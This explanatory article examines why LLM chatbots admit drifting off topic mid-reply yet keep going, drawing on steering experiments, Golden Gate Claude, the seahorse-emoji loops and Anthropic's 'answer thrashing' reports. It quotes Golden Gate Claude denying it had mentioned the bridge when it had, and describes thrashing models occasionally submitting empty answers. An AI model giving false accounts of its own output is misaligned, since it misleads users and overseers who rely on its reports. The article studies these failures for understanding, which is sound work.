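# Why a chatbot may admit it has gone off topic and then carry on in the same reply

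## What the pattern is, and how a chatbot writes a reply

Chatbots built on large language models sometimes wander away from the user's question, write a sentence admitting it, and then go on wandering. All of it happens inside one *reply*, which means everything the model writes in one turn before the user speaks again. Here is an invented example. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the chatbot writes:

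> A soft yolk takes about six minutes in simmering water. Hens lay less in winter because the days are short, so many keepers hang a lamp in the coop. Wait, I'm getting off track. You asked about boiling an egg. A lamp on a timer works best, since the hens need around fourteen hours of light to start laying again.

The sentences about hens and lamps are *drift*, the part of a reply that strays from the user's question. "Wait, I'm getting off track" is a *flag*, a statement by the model that its own reply has gone wrong. A *recovery* is a return to the question that lasts to the end of the reply. This reply has none, because it goes straight back to the lamp. The whole pattern is called *flag without recovery*.

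Released chatbots have shown this pattern, but most of the measurements come from experiments, many of which study the related failures of wrong answers and repetition.

### How the text gets written

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every *token* that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a model typically chooses among tens of thousands or more. A chatbot writes all its text by repeating this step.

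Before the model receives a conversation, software uses a *chat template* to flatten it into a single string. The template puts marker tokens around each message to show whether it came from the user, the model (the "assistant") or the operator's standing instructions (the "system"), so who is speaking is part of the text the model reads. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, shows two chat models tuned from the same base model with quite different markers. It also explains that if a developer leaves off the final marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

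The reply is then generated in a loop. In each round, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and adds it to the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from a shortlist of the top candidates. In an example from Raschka's *autoregressive text generation*, the text is "Every effort moves you" and the chosen token is a comma, so the next call to the model receives the phrase with the comma attached. Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs* similarly defines the procedure as calling a model repeatedly with its own output. The reply ends when it hits a length limit or when the software picks a token that marks the end of the turn, which is chosen by probability like any other token.

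Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. This is called *conditioning*. Software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but this doesn't change the dependence. The user's question and the sentence the model just wrote both enter the calculation as text, and only the template's markers distinguish them.

This makes it easy for a developer to write the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue from there, which is called *prefilling*. In Anthropic's interface for its Claude models, the response continues immediately from the last words supplied, although some of the models now reject such requests. Developers use prefilling to make the model use a particular format, and researchers use it to place the same wrong or irrelevant passage in many replies and see what the model writes next.

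### No delete key

In ordinary generation, a model can't take back a token once it has produced it. As *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) puts it, a mistake "can only be followed by more text". *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had already listed the inability to change earlier output among the weaknesses that come from training models to predict the next word. It illustrated this weakness with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model.

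They asked GPT-4 for the price of a pen that is $2 cheaper than a pencil, when the two together cost $2.50. When the prompt called for the answer before the explanation, GPT-4 wrote that the pen costs $1.25. It then set up the right equations and correctly found that the pencil costs $2.25, but subtracted 2 from 2.25 and got 1.25, to match the answer it had already given. When the prompt called for the reasoning first, GPT-4 reached the correct answer of $0.25. The example shows how a bad sentence that stays in the text can affect what the model writes next. However, it is only one puzzle, given to a model that newer ones have long since replaced, and the failure is a wrong answer rather than drift.

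In the egg example, too, the flag adds a sentence after the text about hens and the lamp but removes none of that text. When the model writes its last sentence, the text in front of it contains a question about eggs, a short answer, a passage about poultry keeping and an admission of having strayed. All four affect what comes next, and text on a subject generally makes more text on that subject likely. A flag can only make a return to the question more likely.

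Some researchers have built models that can delete what they have written. *SequenceMatch* (2023) added a backspace to an ordinary language model. Diab's Reviser writes with cursor actions (insert, move, delete, stop). In its training examples, each token had a one-in-twenty chance of being preceded by a wrong token that was immediately deleted. The resulting models deleted a token they had just repeated with a probability of 0.85 to 0.87, and a correct token with a probability of only 0.01 to 0.04, but they rarely deleted a wrong word that looked plausible. These models are very small, with 100 and 300 million parameters, and they learned to erase single tokens, which is much less than erasing an off-topic paragraph.

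Diffusion language models are another exception. They fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so they can blank out a token and predict it again. *BackPlay* (2026) belongs to a line of work on training them to identify which tokens to redo. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) notes that an ordinary model cannot roll back an early error by itself, and proposes correcting errors one segment at a time.

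### Drifting, detecting, flagging, recovering

When people say a chatbot "noticed it was rambling and got back to the point", they are treating four events as one, though each can happen without the next.

A chatbot can go off topic without admitting it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) made models drift by *steering* them, which means adding a fixed direction to a model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network) while it writes. They took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the activations into a large set of features called *latents*. Many latents seem to stand for a recognisable subject, although their automatically generated labels are often unreliable. When the researchers asked how to organise a closet and strengthened a latent for culinary terms, smaller models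 wrote about cooking throughout the reply and did not say they were off topic.

Detection means that something in the network differs between on-topic and off-topic text in a way that can affect what the model writes next. It doesn't imply awareness. Readers can't see detection in a reply that contains no flag, so researchers either look inside the network or ask the model, as a separate task, whether the text is off topic.

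Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, did the second. They worked with *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before giving an answer. This thinking often contains pauses such as "wait, let me check", which researchers call "aha moments". Yang and colleagues showed the models a question together with a piece of reasoning about a different question, and asked whether the reasoning had solved the question given. Most models classified these passages correctly, and the large ones almost always did. The researchers then prefilled the models' own thinking with the same passages, and the models tended to continue the irrelevant reasoning. This is good evidence that a model can tell relevant from irrelevant reasoning when asked to, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the model while it is writing,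 since it may have the ability without using it.

A model might also detect a problem and write nothing about it. Tsui (2025) gives one reason to expect this in *Self-Correction Bench*. He counted *correction markers*, words that often open a correction, such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hold on", in the examples that developers use to turn a base model into a chatbot. In the training sets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none. People who write example answers don't usually leave their false starts in. Not every marker is a flag, because "however" also opens many sentences in which the writer isn't admitting a problem.

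A chatbot can also admit it has gone off topic without then giving a better answer. McKenzie and colleagues trained a small model on invented replies that go off topic, say so and restart. The model restarted more often afterwards, but its restarts were no more likely than before to improve the answer. It may have learned little more than the phrase, or the steering, which was still active, may have limited how good a second attempt could be. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

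The pattern in the egg example breaks down at the step from flag to recovery. Yang and colleagues read through 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model whose thinking they had started on an irrelevant question. In 29 of them, the model had at least one aha moment, but it re-examined some detail of the irrelevant problem and never flagged the problem itself as the wrong one.

McKenzie and colleagues measured the step differently, with a *judge model*, a second language model that follows written instructions for splitting, labelling or scoring replies. Theirs split each reply wherever the first model explicitly started over and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, started over in 7.4% of its steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%, so about half of the restarts led to something better. An attempt could improve without fully recovering.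 One second attempt at explaining probability scored 75 but still brought in Snell's law, which belongs to optics. Judge models also have biases, including one toward longer texts, which Diab dealt with by trimming texts to the same length before comparing them.

A model can also recover without first noting that it has gone off topic. Yang and colleagues also read 30 successes, and in 9 of them the model returned to the user's question by working through it in the final response, without an aha moment beforehand.

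### Off topic, wrong, repeating

Drift is different from error and repetition. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the right answer is six minutes. A reply that moves on to hens has drifted, even if everything it says about them is true. A reply that says forty minutes is on topic but wrong. A reply that gives the six minutes over and over is on topic and correct, but it is stuck in a loop. To recover, the first reply has to return to the question, the second has to correct its answer, and the third has to stop repeating itself.

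Going off topic can overlap with other failures, such as being wrong or repetitive. Some of the passages that Yang and colleagues planted contained solutions to a slightly altered question, for instance finding the value of a polynomial at 6 when the user wanted it at 8. Such a passage counts as off topic or as wrong depending on how strictly one reads "the question", and the researchers say that their categories overlap. A reply can also be both off topic and repetitive if it loops on an irrelevant subject.

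It's important to distinguish these kinds because some take more work to detect than others. Empty rambling can be spotted without looking at the question, and an irrelevant passage by quickly comparing it with the question, but spotting a wrong solution requires checking the solution itself. The models' accuracy in the identification task fell in that order. Yet drift wasn't easier to recover from than error, and irrelevant passages were among the most damaging of all once they were in the model's own thinking. So without further evidence, we can't assume that a result about wrong answers applies to drift, or the reverse.

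Tsui's tests concern wrong answers, while McKenzie and colleagues' tests concern drift. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately kept repetition out of their count by using a setting that discourages the model from repeating itself and by telling the judge model not to count repeated content as a new attempt.

### Correcting inside a reply, and after it

Most users have seen a chatbot apologise and answer properly after being told "that isn't what I asked". This differs mechanically from changing course within a reply. The template has closed the first reply and opened a new one, and the most recent text is now the user's statement that something went wrong. The off-topic text remains earlier in the conversation, but the model no longer has to break off in the middle of it.

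Much of the older research on self-correction studied this easier arrangement or something close to it. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical set-up in which the model writes a response, a model (often the same one) writes feedback on it, and a further step produces a refined version. They call this post-hoc correction when it starts from a finished response, and generation-time correction when the feedback concerns single steps of the reasoning. Even with a separate feedback stage, their survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves in general tasks from their own prompted feedback alone. A model that flags a mistake in the middle of a reply has even less help, because it has no such stage and must produce the correction in the same pass as the mistake.

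Tsui built his test around that contrast. He took an error as plain as "1 + 1 = 3" and put it in one of two places. In the example he prints, the model ended its turn without a word of correction when the error stood in its own reply. When the same error stood in the user's message, the model answered that this was not correct and gave 2. Because the model plainly knew the answer, ignorance can't explain the silence. The *self-correction blind spot* puts a number on the difference:

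blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's own reply ÷ success rate with the same error in the user's message)

A model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time when the user makes the error and 20% of the time when the error is its own. The blind spot is then 1 − 20/80, or 75%, meaning the model's success rate is 75% lower when the error is its own. Measuring the blind spot requires prefilling, which most closed commercial models don't support, so the tests mainly use open models.

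## Cases seen in released chatbots

Between 2024 and 2026, well-known chatbots produced three kinds of episode that resemble the egg example, each with a different proposed cause. In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025 people who asked ChatGPT or Claude for a seahorse emoji got long strings of wrong emoji and retractions. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models in training sometimes wrote the same wrong answer over and over while calling it wrong. Only the bridge case involved drifting off topic, and the model's admissions of it are doubtful. The chatbots clearly admitted their mistakes in the other two cases, but those mistakes were wrong answers and repetition rather than drift.

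### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's researchers found millions of features inside Claude 3 Sonnet. These features are the same kind of thing as the latents in McKenzie and colleagues' steering experiments. One became active whenever the model received a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic turned this feature up and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours.

Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), describes how the model answered ordinary requests. When a user asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story by writing about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

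We know more about the cause here than in the other cases, because Anthropic created it. The company changed the strength of one feature in the model, and the subject of the replies changed with it. No system prompt had told the model to talk about the bridge, and it had not been trained further on texts about bridges.

This push stays on for the whole reply, so it is just as strong after an apology as before it.

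It is hard to find examples of Golden Gate Claude admitting partway through a reply that it has gone off topic. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* quotes two answers from the day the model was online. One proposes "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican and praises the bird's suspension cables. The other is a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels in which the cook wipes away any fog, pours the chocolate over the bridge and leaves it to dry. Both answers still partly address the request, since the pelican gets a name and the recipe still reads like a recipe. Neither quotation includes an admission, but both are so short that one could have appeared elsewhere in the reply.

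*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) is a longer record, a conversation with 15 replies that a user posted the day after the launch. The model's first message welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the user later asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, the model denied doing so and wrote that the bridge "wasn't mentioned at all in my first response".

The user then proposed a game in which the model had to get through ten replies without naming San Francisco or the bridge. The model accepted, but referred to the "iconic San Francisco bridge" in the same reply. The rule had some effect. When the user asked how it was doing, the model left out both names, though it talked about low fog and wind in the bay area. Two messages later it brought up San Francisco's landmarks again and added, "Let me try to say this without mentioning the massive bridge this time!" This is the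 closest the model comes in the conversation to flagging a lapse unprompted. The words "this time" suggest earlier failures, but the model is stating an intention rather than admitting a mistake, and the reply ends there.

The model clearly admitted failure three times, always after the user had pointed it out. Once, it promised to stick to the beautiful scenery around it, but when the user asked where it was, it described a scene that included the Golden Gate Bridge rising in the west. When the user objected again, the model replied that it "clearly cannot resist" mentioning the bridge, concluded that it should "embrace it", and went on to praise the bridge's beauty.

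That final reply is a doubtful example of flag without recovery, even though it contains both an admission and more talk of the bridge. The admission concerns the previous reply, and it came only because the user complained. The complaint was about the bridge, so an answer about the bridge was arguably on topic. By then the user had also named the bridge or San Francisco in eight messages, which could have led even an unaltered model to talk about the bridge.

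Golden Gate Claude is therefore good evidence that an internal push can cause persistent drift, but these conversations show only detours, denials, and admissions when the model was asked. Researchers had to steer open models to measure how often a model under such a push flags its own drift.

### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that gives each computer character its code, has never included a seahorse emoji, though many people are sure they remember one. Vogel (2025), in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, suggests that language models may have picked up this belief from people's writing, and may also have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

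The trouble starts when a model says there is a seahorse emoji, which does not exist, and then tries to produce it. When the news site Futurism asked Claude Sonnet 4 about the emoji, the model said it existed, gave a unicorn, and continued, "Wait, no – that's a unicorn. Let me correct that". One ChatGPT user watched the model go through dozens of emoji before it settled on a dragon, and another user got hundreds. GPT-5 once wrote "stop brain" after giving a unicorn with two question marks as its "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER".

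In these replies, the chatbot repeatedly flags an error and then makes another of the same kind. It never leaves the user's question, so the replies don't contain any drift. Some of them end well. The German news report *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, from heise, describes a GPT-5 reply that went round in circles but eventually reached the right answer and suggested a combination of emoji as a substitute.

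The last step of the network's calculation helps explain why the second attempt usually fails like the first. The network represents the text so far as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each layer revises them. At the end, the output layer (often called the "lm_head") scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the finished vector with that token's stored vector. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products to get the score, which is higher when the vectors match more closely.

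To output "hello", the network has to build a vector that resembles the stored one for "hello". Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces Brian Huang's explanation of how this applies to the emoji. The network builds something like the sum of "seahorse" and "emoji". The same method would lead to the horse emoji for a horse, but there is no seahorse emoji, so the highest score goes to a nearby emoji, which in Huang's account is a fish.

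Here is a small invented version, in which the vectors have only three numbers and the finished vector is (1, 1, 2):

| Token | Sea animal | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The word "the" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To turn a score *s* into a probability, the software computes e^*s* and divides it by the sum of these values for all tokens. The fish and the horse get about 41% each, the word "seahorse" 15% and "the" 2%. A seahorse emoji with the vector (1, 1, 1) would have had the highest score, 4, but the vocabulary has no such entry. The probabilities still add up to 100%, and they don't show that the fish and the horse are stand-ins.

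Vogel looked for this inside a model with the *logit lens*. The output layer is normally applied only to the finished vector, but the logit lens also applies it to the unfinished vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the token the model would favour if it stopped there. According to Spicker's retelling in *The Model Has No Seahorse* (2026), the late layers contained something that worked like "seahorse + emoji", and the failure came only when the output layer had to convert it into a token. Spicker adds that different models produce different wrong emoji because the tokens closest to the missing seahorse depend on each model's training texts and vocabulary.

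The reply now introduces a seahorse emoji but shows a unicorn. Ordinary knowledge of what the two animals look like is enough to detect the mismatch, and "wait, no" is a natural continuation. But the correction then begins with words like "the seahorse emoji is", so the network again builds a vector that has no matching token, and the output layer again selects a nearby one. In Spicker's terms, the model corrects itself from knowledge of the world (this is a dolphin) when it needs knowledge of its vocabulary (there is no seahorse token).

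According to Spicker, the rejected emoji also make the model less likely to repeat answers it has already tried, which would explain why the replies include so many different animals. The loop ends when the reply reaches its length limit, when the model settles on an emoji as close enough, or when it stops trying and correctly writes that no seahorse emoji exists.

This explanation fits the replies well, but the direct evidence for it must come from an open model, because the logit lens requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers don't have that access for ChatGPT or Claude, so they can only infer that these models fail in the same way. The lens is also imprecise, because it applies the output layer to vectors from earlier layers, which the output layer wasn't trained to decode.

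Spicker goes further and blames the vocabulary alone, arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and that more facts wouldn't help. The comparison in heise's report counts against this. Gemini and Meta AI can't produce a seahorse emoji either, yet both had information about Vogel's post and simply answered that the emoji doesn't exist. A single correct fact seems to have kept them from making repeated attempts. The missing token explains why each attempt fails, but the model only tries because it falsely believes the emoji exists. heise suspects that ChatGPT's strong tendency to give a definite answer rather than admit it doesn't know also contributes. This would help explain why the attempts go on for so long, though the report's only evidence is the reply itself.

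The same caution applies to Spicker's second example, the rare but properly formed word "ununderstandable". Reddit users reported that some models denied it was a word and others defined it wrongly, though Spicker couldn't verify these reports. Spicker sees the same structure as in the seahorse case, but a model can spell a rare word out of smaller tokens, so nothing is missing from its vocabulary. The reports also don't mention any model flagging its mistake and then trying again.

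The mechanism also doesn't explain why models flag this particular error so readily. In Tsui's printed example, the model left "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected in its own reply, even though that error is at least as easy to spot as a unicorn in place of a seahorse.

### Answer thrashing

The seahorse loop starts with a request that no model can satisfy. Anthropic has described a similar loop, which it calls *answer thrashing*, on tasks that do have a right answer. Anthropic reports how it tested each new model in a document called a system card, and the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each have a section on answer thrashing. Both cards place it with their material on *model welfare*, which concerns whether an AI system could have experiences that matter morally.

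*Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, defines the term as a behaviour during training in which the model is about to write one word but writes another, recognises the mistake, and then makes it again, repeatedly. In one example, the model's reasoning had arrived at 405 or 810 milliwatts, but it kept writing 81.0 and wrote "I keep writing the wrong number!" In another, it repeatedly wrote `UseFieldNameByDefault` instead of the variable name `UseDefaultIfEmpty` and commented "I literally cannot help myself".

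These flags are very explicit, but the model usually gets out of the loop eventually and completes its task. Occasionally it gives up and submits an empty answer. Most thrashing is therefore slow recovery, and only these occasional failures count as flagging without recovery.

The behaviour is also rare. *Answer Thrashing* estimates that it appears in about 0.01% of transcripts for Mythos Preview, or one in 10,000, which is roughly 70% less than for Opus 4.6. If the transcripts were counted in a comparable way for both models, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about one in 3,000. Because the behaviour occurs during training, we can't tell from either figure how often users will encounter it.

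*Answer Thrashing* does not explain what causes the loop. It says the model "intends" one word and outputs another, which only describes the behavior. A missing token cannot be the cause, because any model can write digits and variable names. There is also no sign that anyone had boosted a feature, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

The natural guess is therefore that a competing answer causes the error. The model might have learned something that makes it strongly favour 81.0 when it has to give a number, even after its own reasoning has arrived at 810. It would then flag the error by comparing the number it wrote with the reasoning above it, much as with the unicorn. The correction would fail because the model would favour the wrong answer again each time it tried to give the number.

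The wrong versions in the examples begin like the right ones, which fits this guess. The number 81.0 has the same digits as 810, and both variable names start with "Use". The model may be starting correctly and then going wrong partway through. With only two examples, this could easily be a coincidence. A proper test would compare the scores of the right and wrong answers at every attempt, then weaken whatever supports the wrong one and see whether the loop stops.

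Anthropic looked for signs of emotion inside the network during these episodes, using *probes*, small detectors fitted to a model's activations to respond to a particular concept. On average over 40 examples from Mythos Preview, the probe readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop, and returned to their usual level when the model recovered. The readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell at the first wrong answer and rose again at the recovery. In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about the earlier card, Papirus mentions active features for panic, frustration and anxiety in Opus 4.6.

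If the probe readings rise at the first wrong answer and stay high until the model recovers, something in the network seems to register the error almost immediately and keep registering it. The model would then be detecting the problem but failing to correct it. However, the text of these episodes is full of outbursts such as "AAAAAA", and a probe for outrage may simply respond to outraged text. This would not easily explain the jump at the first error, because the outbursts come afterwards. The readings also don't show whether anything like frustration helps to keep the loop going. Researchers could test that by turning the emotion features down and checking whether the model recovers sooner.

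*Answer Thrashing* lists thrashing as a potential welfare concern because the model registers that something is wrong, expresses distress and can't fix the problem straight away. Papirus reports that when Anthropic interviewed Opus 4.6 before its release, the model named this kind of conflict as a leading candidate for negative experience in a system like itself. Such remarks are weak evidence of suffering, because a language model has learned from people's descriptions of their feelings and can produce similar ones whether or not it feels anything. An active feature for panic shows that the network represents panic, but it also does this when it reads a novel in which a character panics. According to Papirus, nobody knows whether the model is panicking.

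### Which cause, and how often

In each of these cases, a flag changes the text but doesn't remove the cause of the trouble. The bridge feature stays high, the vocabulary still has no seahorse emoji, and whatever favours 81.0 presumably still does. Golden Gate Claude couldn't turn its feature down by anything it wrote, and only Anthropic could do so. The seahorse loop, however, ends as soon as the model writes that the emoji doesn't exist.

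A chatbot that is thrashing may reach the right answer if it keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, about 11% of loops would still be running after ten attempts (0.8¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because each wrong answer can make another more or less likely. Trying again never helps with the seahorse emoji, because the chance of success is zero at every attempt.

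The evidence for the causes also varies in how direct it is. Anthropic produced the bridge talk by changing a feature, which is very direct evidence. Vogel read the internals of a model as it failed to produce a seahorse, but didn't change anything. The probes in the thrashing episodes measured how the network reacted to the error, but they don't explain what caused it.

A transcript alone rarely shows whether the cause was a missing token or a competing answer. The pattern of wrong answers is an unreliable clue, even though a missing token might be expected to produce many different ones and a competing answer the same one every time. After a long search for a seahorse emoji, which Unicode doesn't include, GPT-5 presented a unicorn as its final answer. Someone who saw only a stretch with several unicorns, and didn't know that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist, could reasonably conclude that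 the unicorn was a competing answer.

These cases also don't let anyone estimate how common the pattern is. People shared the seahorse replies because they were funny, and they had no reason to share a reply that just said "there isn't one". heise compared several assistants but didn't say how many times it asked each one, and a chatbot that samples its tokens may answer differently the next time. Golden Gate Claude was online for a day and had been altered in a way that ordinary chatbots aren't. The only available rate, for thrashing, comes from training. Estimating a rate for ordinary use would require replies that weren't selected for being strange.

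A user who receives the egg reply is in a similar position. A feature for poultry may have been unusually active, or training may have left a strong link between hens and winter lighting. It's also possible that nothing unusual happened inside the network, and that two sentences about hens were enough to make a third likely.

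## Why earlier text pulls the rest of the reply along

Two sentences about hens can make a third likely because every token in a reply depends on the tokens before it. The *chain rule* of probability states this exactly. If *q* is the user's question and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of the reply, then

P(reply | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

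where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is true of any sequence, including a letter or a week of weather, so it doesn't show that chatbots must wander. From the second factor onwards, though, the model's own words stand beside the user's question.

Training has the same word-by-word form. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) write the standard training objective as a sum with one term per word, which measures how improbable the actual next word was under the model. Because the terms are logarithms, reducing the sum makes the training texts as a whole more probable under the model. The model therefore learns to continue texts as their writers did, and a writer who has spent two sentences on hens often writes a third. After this first stage, developers also train chatbots to answer questions.

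What people sometimes call a model's "commitment" to a topic or a wrong answer is an effect of conditioning on the earlier text, not a stored decision. If someone asked the egg question in a fresh session and prefilled the reply with the same sentences about hens, the same model would give the next token the same probabilities. The network may infer where a passage is heading, but only from the text.

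### A toy example

Suppose a longer version of the egg reply has four sentences about hens before the flag. The numbers here are invented. At the start, the odds that the next sentence stays on topic are 19 to 1. Each off-topic sentence divides the odds by 4, and a flag multiplies them by 20.

| What the reply contains | Odds of staying on topic | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer about eggs | 19 | 95% |
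| One off-topic sentence | 19/4 | 83% |
| Two | 19/16 | 54% |
| Three | 19/64 | 23% |
| Four | 19/256 | 7% |
| Four, then a flag | 380/256 | 60% |
| Four, then a flag, with the original cause still dividing the odds by 4 | 95/256 | 27% |

Multiplying and dividing odds imitates how a model turns scores into probabilities. Lowering the on-topic score by about 1.4 relative to the off-topic score divides the on-topic odds by 4. Real sentences don't have a fixed strength like this, and a real model scores tokens, not sentences.

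The flag in this example has a strong effect, but four in ten replies still go straight back to the hens. After only one off-topic sentence, the same flag would have raised the chance that the next sentence is on topic to 99%. The first sentence after the flag also matters. Suppose an on-topic sentence multiplies the odds of staying on topic by 4 and an off-topic one divides them by 4. One sentence about eggs would then raise the chance of another from 60% to 86%, while one about hens would lower it to 27%. Two replies from the same model, identical up to the flag, could end quite differently because of one random draw.

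### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A flag can fail for different reasons, and researchers could tell these apart by interrupting a reply just after the flag and changing something.

The drifted text may keep the drift going. The hens might have got in through one unlucky draw that affected the rest of the reply only through the sentences it led to. In that case, deleting those sentences would bring the odds back to at least 19 to 1, and looking for an original cause to remove would achieve nothing.

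Alternatively, the original cause may still be acting, as in Golden Gate Claude. Deleting the drifted text would then help only for a while. In the toy example, the next sentence would stay on topic 83% of the time, compared with 95% without the cause, so the reply would probably drift again before long. Removing the cause would help even with the hens still in the text, raising the chance that the sentence after the flag stays on topic from 27% to 60%. Researchers can test this in steering experiments by switching off the steering and keeping the text.

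It's also possible that the flag is a learned phrase with little effect on what follows. The model would write "Wait, I'm getting off track" because similar words often follow similar text. In the toy example, the flag would then multiply the odds of returning to the topic by about 1 instead of 20, and the chance of returning would stay near 7%. The small model that McKenzie and colleagues trained to restart may be an example of this. This explanation leaves open what sustains the drift, so it is compatible with either of the others. Researchers would have to delete the flag to test it.

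| Explanation | Delete the drifted text | Remove the original cause | Delete only the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drifted text sustains the drift | The reply returns to the question | Little changes | Fewer replies return |
| The original cause sustains the drift | The drift soon starts again | The reply returns to the question | Fewer replies return |
| The flag has little effect | Depends on what sustains the drift | Depends on what sustains the drift | Little changes |

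*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports something close to a deletion experiment, though it concerns wrong answers in a task that runs over many turns. Researchers removed older mistakes by keeping only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model performed significantly better as they kept fewer turns, as one would expect if written mistakes lead to more mistakes. However, this also removed correct turns, which the model didn't need for the task, so some of the gain may have come from the shorter text. Prompts that told models to check their own work didn't fully remove the problem. They made reasoning models overthink, and the checking used up space in the context.

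An experiment with arithmetic shows that earlier text can affect what a model writes next even when it is irrelevant to the right answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied, so a model could write it without using the rest of its answer. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models were nevertheless more accurate and more confident about the last digit when the digits before it were correct than when they were wrong. The multiplication problem was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the digits already written. The network's internal state must also have differed between correct and wrong beginnings, though the models couldn't produce the whole correct answer themselves.

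### Copying and repetition

Text makes more of the same text likely, and this has been measured most clearly with repetition. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They made the same comparison for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, writing each out 100 times in a row and recording the probability of every token in every copy.

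After one earlier copy of a sentence, more than 90% of its tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising as the copies accumulated, then levelled off near a ceiling. This happened even with the random strings, which the model had no other basis for continuing. The probability rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind a model writes when it always picks its most probable token. In one reply about a lunar crater, such a model repeated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" until the end.

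Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a simple shortcut. When the current words match an earlier passage, it copies whatever came next in that passage. Each copy adds another passage to match. People rarely write like this. In the Wikipedia texts that the model learned from, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the sentence before.

Their model had 750 million parameters and no training as a chatbot, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. Xu and colleagues also got the model to repeat itself less by training it further on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty for making the next copy likely. It still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. However, Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, still list repetitive text among the undesirable output that models can start producing under greedy decoding.

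Copying explains only part of drift. It could help bring back the words "lamp" and "hens" in the egg reply, but the last sentence of that reply adds a new fact about fourteen hours of light, which the model can't have copied from earlier in the reply. Copying may matter more in replies with many flags. After several rounds of a wrong seahorse emoji followed by "wait, no", the text has a pattern of flags followed by more wrong emojis, and a model that continued this pattern would produce more of both. No one seems to have tested this on the seahorse replies.

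### Do errors have to pile up?

According to a well-known argument, long replies are almost bound to fail. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, regardless of the tokens before it, a 100-token reply has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being entirely correct. For a 500-token reply, the chance is about 0.7%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this version of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

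The calculation gives the chance that nothing ever goes wrong. That isn't the chance that the reply is on topic at the end, because a reply may leave the topic and come back. Suppose that at each step an on-topic reply has a 1% chance of leaving the topic, while an off-topic reply has a 10% chance of returning. In the long run, departures and returns balance when

share on topic × 1% = share off topic × 10%

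which puts 1/11 of the text, or about 9%, off topic. After 500 steps, only 0.7% of replies would never have left the topic, but about 91% would be on it.

The result depends heavily on the chance of returning to the topic, which the pull of earlier text would reduce. If that chance started at 10% but halved with every further off-topic step, about 81% of drifts would never end, and nearly every reply would end up off topic if it went on long enough. Neither calculation describes a real model, but they show that finding out whether errors accumulate requires measuring how often a model recovers as well as how often it slips.

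*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and rules out recovery by assuming that adding more tokens to both never brings them closer. The assumption is reasonable when counting wrong tokens, since later tokens don't delete them. But a reply that talks about hens for two sentences and then fully answers the question has recovered in the sense that matters to the user.

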